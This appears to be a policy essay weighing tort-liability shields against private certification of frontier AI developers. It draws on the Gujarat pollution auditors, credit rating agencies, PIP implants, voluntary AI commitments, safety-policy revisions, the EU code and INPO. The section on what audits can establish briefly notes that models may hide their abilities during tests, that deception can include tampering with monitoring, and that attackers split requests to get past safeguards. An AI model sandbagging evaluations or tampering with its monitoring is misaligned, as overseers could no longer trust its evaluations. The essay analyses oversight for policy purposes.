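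Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings on tort reform and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally had not harmed patients. They acknowledge that a study can find no effect because its data are too imprecise to detect one. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the work.

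The review also covers doctors who have something much closer to full immunity. Active-duty patients on American military bases cannot sue their doctors for malpractice, and Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that these doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. Some of the omitted procedures were probably wasteful. A shielded AI developer might also cut tests that it had run only to look careful in court, but it would have to judge which tests those were, and a mistake would harm people outside the company.

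### AI laws that reward following NIST's framework

Legislators have already attached legal benefits to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the dangers of AI systems. These laws protect companies mainly from legal action by the state, whereas the proposed exchange would protect them from tort lawsuits.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework.

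TRAIGA would not affect the hospital's case, because the hospital could not sue under the act and the developer could not use the act's defense to block a negligence claim.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, took a similar approach. It covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and only the attorney general could enforce it. Companies that met its requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. If they found and fixed a violation, following NIST's framework could have helped them establish a defense. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect.

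Neither law therefore provides evidence about what happens when compliance protects AI developers from private lawsuits. Ohio's Data Protection Act comes closer. It concerns stolen data rather than AI, but it gives companies that follow NIST's security framework a defense against lawsuits by victims.

### What carries over to AI developers

The precedents differ from the AI bills in ways that probably matter for safety.

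| Law | Can a company sell without approval? | Who judges its safety? | What can an injured person still get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act | Yes | A court, after the breach | Contract damages; tort damages if the security program fell short |
| SAFETY Act designation | Yes | Homeland Security | Damages up to the required insurance |
| SAFETY Act certification | Yes | Homeland Security | Little from the seller unless it lied in its application |
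| Device law after *Riegel* | No, for the riskiest devices | The FDA | Damages if the manufacturer broke a federal rule |
| Vaccine Injury Act | No | The FDA | Payment from a fund; damages in a few kinds of lawsuit |
| Ohio HB 628 | Yes | A private certifier, licensed by the attorney general | Damages only with strong proof of listed misconduct |

Ohio's AI bill would make participation voluntary, let a private body judge safety and give victims no source of compensation to replace lawsuits. None of the older laws does all three. Supporters can fairly point out that makers of medical devices and vaccines kept improving their products with little fear of lawsuits, but a public regulator could keep those products off the market.

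The medical studies are the best guide to how much protection from lawsuits might weaken precautions, but their results conflict. Caps on damages may have had no effect on patients, or may have raised avoidable injuries by 10–15%. A full shield for AI developers could do more harm than a cap, because a cap still lets patients recover their medical costs and lost earnings. Developers also pay more directly for their mistakes than insured doctors do, so a shield would remove more deterrence.

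Even the higher estimate would not rule out the exchange. If a shield raised the harm from certified models by 12%, the certifiers' rules would have to reduce harm by about 11% to leave the public no worse off overall. A competent certifier might well manage that, but a lax one would not. In either case, the people who were still hurt would have lost most of their claims.

To protect those people, legislators could require certified developers to carry insurance, as under the SAFETY Act, and limit damages to the insured amount instead of abolishing them. If the developer had to carry $100 million of coverage, the hospital could still recover its full $40 million by proving negligence, provided other victims of the same attack had not used up the money. Insurers would also still have a reason to reward better safeguards.

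A fund like the one for vaccines would pay victims more reliably. The developer in the earlier example earns about $68 billion a year, so a levy of 0.1% would raise $68 million, enough to cover the hospital's loss and leave $28 million for other claims and administration. But the vaccine tax is the same for careful and careless manufacturers. A levy on AI developers would encourage care only if developers whose models caused more harm paid more, and the fund would then have to work out whose model the criminal had used.

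## Do certifiers stay strict when developers choose and pay them?

A liability shield discourages developers from taking care. Strict certifiers could make up for this, but critics fear that competition among certifiers would make them lax. A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick the one most likely to approve its models, which gives certifiers that depend on developers' fees a reason to be lenient. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, put this objection to Hadfield and Freedman.

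A certifier might go easy on a developer because the developer pays its fee, because the developer can switch to another certifier next year, or because nobody would find out. Each problem needs a different remedy. If a common fund paid the fees, certifiers would still want to please the developers that choose them. If a public body assigned the certifiers, they would have less reason to please developers, but a certifier could still skip the tests and collect its fee, so somebody would have to repeat some of the tests to catch this.

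### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested all three remedies together, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

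The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was usually too little to cover a proper audit.
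- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors often underreported pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, while the engineers put 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

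The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at once, and these same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not because better auditors had joined.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The regulator tended to tolerate small violations, but it usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its power if the factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest audits therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

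The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

The result is harder to apply to AI because pollution is much easier to measure than safety. Honest engineers testing the same chimney should get similar readings, but evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Repeating a certifier's tests would show whether it ran them properly, but wouldn't show whether it chose the right tests.

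### Ratings, breast implants and electrical goods

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If one agency seemed likely to give a poor rating, a bank could go to another. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the federal commission that investigated the crisis.

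Honest mistakes about house prices explain part of this failure, but there is also evidence of bias. Strobl and Xia (cited by Duflo and colleagues) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex mortgage bonds more accurately than its team that dealt with clients.

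The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had chosen and paid, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

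TÜV Rheinland may have done little more than the law required, rather than gone easy on PIP to keep it as a client. European law didn't generally require surprise visits, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017. The EU has since made them compulsory at least once every five years. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims, which gives other certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would mostly remove that incentive for AI certifiers by protecting them from lawsuits.

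Supporters of private certification prefer the example of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods for fire and shock hazards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites UL as evidence that companies will pay for voluntary certification if people avoid products without it. Manufacturers choose and pay UL, just as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies.

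However, UL also had to satisfy people other than the manufacturers who paid it. Fire insurers backed it from its beginnings in the 1890s, and they lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building. Retailers often refuse to stock electrical goods without a recognized safety mark, and many electrical and building codes require tested equipment. UL also inspects factories unannounced. If its mark became unreliable, insurers and code officials could stop accepting it, and manufacturers would have little reason to pay for it.

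| Certifier | Who chose and paid it | Who had reason and means to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The factory | The regulator, which rarely did | About 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | The researchers, from a central fund | Engineers who repeated 20% of readings | About 5% falsely within the limit |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | The bank selling the bonds | Investors and regulators, who mostly relied on the ratings | Top ratings for bonds that soon lost value |
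| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | Public authorities, which required little testing | Years of undetected fraud |
| UL | The manufacturer | Insurers, retailers and code officials | Trusted for more than a century |

Certifiers can stay strict when their clients pay them, but the arrangement is dangerous when nobody else with something to lose from a bad certificate checks their work. Insurers helped keep Underwriters Laboratories (UL) honest, but a liability shield would give them less reason to care whether an AI developer's certificate is accurate.

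Protection from lawsuits would also make the certificate more like a bond rating. Bank regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a top rating was valuable even if it was wrong. A developer would likewise want a certificate for the legal protection, regardless of what the certificate revealed about the model.

### The safeguards in the AI proposals

Gujarat's old system already had several of the safeguards that Ball and the state bills rely on. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor that filed false reports and void its reports for other factories. This resembles Ball's collective penalty, under which all of a certifier's clients lose protection when the certifier loses its license. Auditors still filed false reports, because the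 regulator rarely checked them. It considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

A license review will therefore achieve little if officials read only what the certifier sends them. They need their own evidence, which they could get by hiring a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. If five developers each had one such audit a year, repeating a fifth of the work might cost about $1 million in total. That is very little compared with developers' revenue, though the second evaluator would need the same access to the models as the first.

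Conflict-of-interest rules help less when a certifier has few potential clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A certifier would need at least seven equal clients to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could earn money from other work, but that creates its own conflicts. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from consulting for it.

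California's ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but a certifier can still expect a disappointed client to leave. Public reports would help more if they gave enough detail for other experts to find mistakes. Publication alone isn't enough, since the credit rating agencies published their ratings of mortgage bonds and were still too lenient. In early 2026, AI evaluations usually took place under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

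Neither Ball nor the state bills would adopt Gujarat's central payment and random assignment. In a voluntary scheme, a developer can leave if it dislikes the certifier it is assigned. Assignment would also end the competition that Hadfield hopes will produce better methods. Legislators could keep much of that competition by letting each developer choose whose safety standards to follow, while the licensing body assigns and pays a different organization to test the developer's compliance.

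### Would an official revoke the license?

Ball's collective penalty works only if officials are willing to use it. In the earlier example, Company A saved $10 million a year by using a lenient certifier, and would have switched only if the annual chance of revocation reached 20%. Suppose the commission has a 20% chance each year of discovering serious negligence, but would revoke the certifier's license in only one in four cases. The annual chance of revocation is then 5%, so Company A keeps its lenient certifier.

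The history of large auditors gives reason to doubt that officials would punish a lax certifier. Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 over its destruction of Enron documents, and the firm collapsed, leaving only four large accounting firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping clients evade taxes, and prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. The three big credit rating agencies also kept their official status after the 2008 financial crisis.

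Revoking an AI certifier's license would do less damage to its clients, because they could keep selling their models even without protection from tort lawsuits. Suppose four leading developers use the same certifier, each expects 40 lawsuits like the hospital's a year, and each needs six months to get a new certificate. Each would face 20 lawsuits in that time. Ball's safe harbor saves $3.5 million per lawsuit in the earlier example, so each developer would lose about $70 million, which a company with annual revenue of $68 billion could easily survive.

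But developers would have much more at stake if they faced billions of dollars in possible claims. They would then lobby hard against revocation, perhaps by warning that lawsuits would help China overtake them, so officials would find it easiest to revoke when developers had the least to lose. The exception is probably a public disaster, when anger at the certifier might outweigh the lobbying. The threat of revocation might therefore work after a disaster but do little to keep certifiers strict from day to day.

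Smaller penalties would be more credible because they would punish the certifier without removing protection from every developer it had approved. In 2015, for example, the rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage bond for a year. An AI licensing body could similarly bar a certifier from taking new clients, suspend its license for cyberattack risks only, or make it repeat a bad audit at its own expense.

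### Who could do the work in 2026

Few people are qualified to audit AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body. Large accounting and security firms could supply more people, but few have experience with the dangers specific to frontier models.

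Brundage and colleagues thought this workforce could probably give every frontier developer a basic audit, but not the most thorough kind. The White House accord is already increasing demand, and Stan reported that its signatories had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Access has improved for some evaluators. At the start of 2026, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks or less. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm.

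Evaluators get their money mainly from philanthropists and from the companies they evaluate. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Its founder, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is mainly a research institute, though it plans some pilot audits, so it won't add much auditing capacity itself.

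*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

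Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and disclosing them is better than hiding them. The objection about authority is more serious, but exchanging certification for liability protection could help address it. Anthropic would lose some public trust if it ended METR's access today. Under Ball's plan, a developer that shut out its certifier would also lose its liability protection, at least until it found another certifier.

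A group of evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and published a first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars fees that depend on the findings and lets evaluators choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues want to go further, with formal accreditation and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it. They also call for urgent research into payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy. Ball, Weil, Ramakrishnan and a member of Fathom's staff, who disagree about the shield, all contributed to their paper, though not all necessarily endorse every part of it.

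### What an audit can establish

Even a competent, independent auditor can't certify that a frontier model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit to make clear how much confidence each justifies.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
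| Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; favorable results that the developer picked selectively | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large training runs that the developer didn't disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
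| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | New methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

By January 2026, auditors had carried out only a few pilots at the limited level. Brundage and colleagues expected moderate audits to be possible by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon, but they were very unsure.

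A limited audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would be useful, but the criminal who attacked the hospital may have had months to find a way past the safeguards. A model could do at least as much harm as the worst behavior testers discover, and may be able to do more.

An audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead. The developer might relax a filter the following week, or give one customer a version with fewer restrictions. A criminal might split an attack into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. A thief might steal the model's weights and run it without the safeguards. Some models may also hide their abilities during tests. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing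 faster than the methods for evaluating them.

An annual certificate could protect a developer long after the evidence behind it is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a system changes in ways that undermine them. This is sensible for safety, but it would make a liability shield less predictable and so less attractive to developers.

Deliberate deception is a bigger problem, because the audits available in 2026 are poor at detecting it. The auditor mostly has to trust what the developer chooses to show it, much as TÜV Rheinland trusted PIP. Under Ohio's bill, the hospital could overcome the shield by proving that the developer had lied to its certifier and that the lie led to the attack. But the proof would probably be in the developer's internal emails, and if a judge dismissed the case before the hospital's lawyers could demand them, the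 lie might never be discovered.

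## Do developers join and keep to voluntary schemes while rivals race?

Even a strict certifier can check only the developers that hire it, and only while they stay. Developers often join when their promises require almost no sacrifice. They find out how hard it is to comply a year or two later, when a safeguard would delay a release and a rival is about to launch. AI companies have made several rounds of voluntary promises since 2023, and the chemical and nuclear power industries have run voluntary schemes for decades.

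### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them a year later. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to protect their models' weights from theft, to reward people who reported flaws, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept these promises, and a company that broke one faced no penalty.

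In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked companies' compliance themselves. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently answered the 30 questions for every company, 480 in all. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

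The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. So the companies that matter most for frontier risk did better than the rest. Scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals, because some promises were much harder to keep than others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
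|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Very few gave evidence of work that doesn't attract customers. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights.

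A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no published evidence, and a company may guard its weights well but sensibly decline to explain how. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many because they generated neither. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making a promise.

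At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies each promised to publish a safety framework that set limits on acceptable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within those limits. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

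*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish, using criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so companies were leaving out measures that a rival had already found workable.

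Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. Companies can easily join a scheme with such vague terms, but their compliance then means almost nothing. A certifier could help even without a liability shield, because it would have to decide whether a developer had passed or failed.

### Safety policies that allow for rivals

By 2025 the leading developers had their own detailed safety policies, and competition had begun to shape them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could contribute to severe harm, until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

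OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, announcing that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective."

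Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but there is a sensible argument for it. If a rival releases a model that will write attack code for anyone, a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network will use that model. OpenAI's filter then prevents little harm and still annoys legitimate customers.

But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. If the rival blocks 10% of requests for attack code and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 20% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the change added little risk, because criminals could already use the rival's model.

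The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards but does not require it to, and the company might keep them to avoid the embarrassment of the public announcement the clause requires. Still, a developer that planned to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did would not need the clause.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

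This worked for a while. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, though no law required them to. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to stop people with modest skills from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it built better filters than it would have without the promise. The voluntary policies also gave legislators in California and New York a model for later laws requiring developers to publish such policies.

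In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its plans now appear in a published roadmap. "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals," Anthropic (2026) explained, and it promised to grade its own progress toward them.

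The company gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies did not settle whether they were dangerous. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action." For example, a RAND report had concluded that no company could yet protect its weights from the most capable state hackers, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

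The third reason matters most here. Anthropic kept its promise at the level where, by its own account, the burden of the safeguards was reasonable, but changed it before reaching the levels where the burden might have been prohibitive. It deserves some credit for explaining the change openly and for rejecting the option of defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, as in the race model. That may well be true, but it was as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won public trust for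 it. A company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could also give this explanation.

The new policy did add some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have independent experts review it. But the company can rewrite these rules too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was out by July, retains an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors." California's SB 53, which holds developers to their published frameworks, would not have prevented the February rewrite.

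### Europe's code of practice

None of these promises brought developers a legal benefit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does, so it is the nearest existing test of whether developers will opt in to get one. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies to developers of the most advanced models.

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on these developers, and those that sign the voluntary code can show that they comply with the act by following the code. Those that don't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means," according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

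Most of the leading American developers joined. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

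Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," Euronews (2025) reported. If following the code would cost more than following the law alone, Meta could save money by refusing to sign and proving its compliance separately.

The code is encouraging evidence that developers will join voluntary schemes, but it makes joining the American exchange look more likely than it is. A developer that rejects the EU code still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, so signing adds relatively little to its costs. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for the developer in the earlier examples, which has revenue of about $68 billion a year. If signing cut its annual chance of such a fine from 4% to 2%, it would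 save $40 million a year on average. That is less than the $65 million that a week's delay costs the same developer, but it would have to do most of the safety work whether or not it signed. An American developer that turned down a certifier could skip the work and accept the risk of lawsuits.

There has been little time to find out whether signatories comply when doing so is against their interests. The act's duties began in August 2025, and the Commission acknowledged that signatories might need longer to carry out some measures, such as stronger cybersecurity. Its power to fine these developers began only in August 2026.

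### Federal tests and the September accord

The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary participation. In August 2026, it finished designing cybersecurity tests of how well the most advanced American models could hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

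CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework in September. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether participating developers have agreed to anything demanding.

Governments can also undermine voluntary testing. The US administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It dropped this request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. A developer that had volunteered for British testing had good reason to comply, since refusing would have annoyed its own government. A legal duty to submit to outside tests would have been harder to set aside.

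The accord that six developers signed on 29 September shows how quickly companies can join a scheme when the terms are light. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had suggested it and circulated a draft after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. It was one page long and had no penalties or timetable, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

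Meta joined the accord even though it had refused to sign Europe's code the year before. The accord asked for much less. Signatories agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check whether these worked, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

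In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan reported that they must hire auditors by the end of the month, form internal teams to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. No deadline applies to the audits themselves, so a developer could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little to examine, and still meet every deadline.

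*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but said it left important questions unanswered. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. Companies in other industries have tried self-regulation, with very different results.

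### Chemical companies without sanctions

The American chemical industry launched a program called Responsible Care in 1988. The public had lost trust in chemical companies, especially after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to the program's principles on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. For more than a decade, no outside auditor checked whether members followed these principles.

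King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, in a sample of about 1,500 companies. Bigger plants pollute more, and some chemicals are dirtier to make, so they controlled for each plant's size and products, as Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002).

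Members improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions."

Members might have done even worse without the program, since companies that chose to belong to the association may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. But the study is far better evidence than the AI scorecards, because it measured pollution rather than published promises and had a comparison group.

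Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways a voluntary scheme can go wrong. Companies with poor records may be the most eager to join, because they gain the most from the scheme's reputation. After joining, they may do little, because outsiders can't tell them from the members that work hard. Companies that never join still benefit if the industry's reputation improves.

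An AI certification scheme with competent auditors would avoid some of this, because a developer that did nothing could lose its certificate and, with it, a protection from tort lawsuits that uncertified developers don't have. The chemical industry eventually came to a similar view of the need for checks, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now describes third-party audits as mandatory for members.

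### Nuclear plants that insure each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known successful voluntary scheme. American utilities created it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though no law required them to. INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect every nuclear plant in the country, grades each plant, and presses its owner to fix the problems they find. In the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits INPO with a large part in transforming the industry's safety.

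The title refers to the utilities' position. If one plant had another serious accident, the public might turn against all of them. They also faced a direct financial threat under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs who pays for a nuclear accident. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute. As of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress, the charge could reach about $138 million per reactor, or roughly $13 billion in total.

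So a utility in Illinois could owe hundreds of millions of dollars because a utility in Georgia had trained its operators badly. According to Devanney, an engineer who blogs about nuclear power, Three Mile Island made the utilities realize that they were in effect insuring each other, and they set up INPO in response.

Insurance also explains why every utility joined and stayed. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insured. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, INPO's grades also affect the price and extent of a plant's coverage. An owner that ignores a bad grade therefore pays more for insurance every year, even without an accident.

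Compliance took longer, and some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to the same slides. Senior executives reviewed the organization and decided to give it more authority. INPO can now take its concerns to a company's board, and its pressure has led to leadership changes and can lead to a plant shutdown. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also credits its exclusive focus on nuclear safety, the involvement of chief executives, and its independence from its members and the regulator. He lists confidentiality among its strengths, since operators speak more frankly when the public will not read the report.

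INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's inspections had not fixed the plant's problems. A utility knows that if it resists INPO for long enough, it may have to deal with the commission instead. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a US presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said the new body should add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

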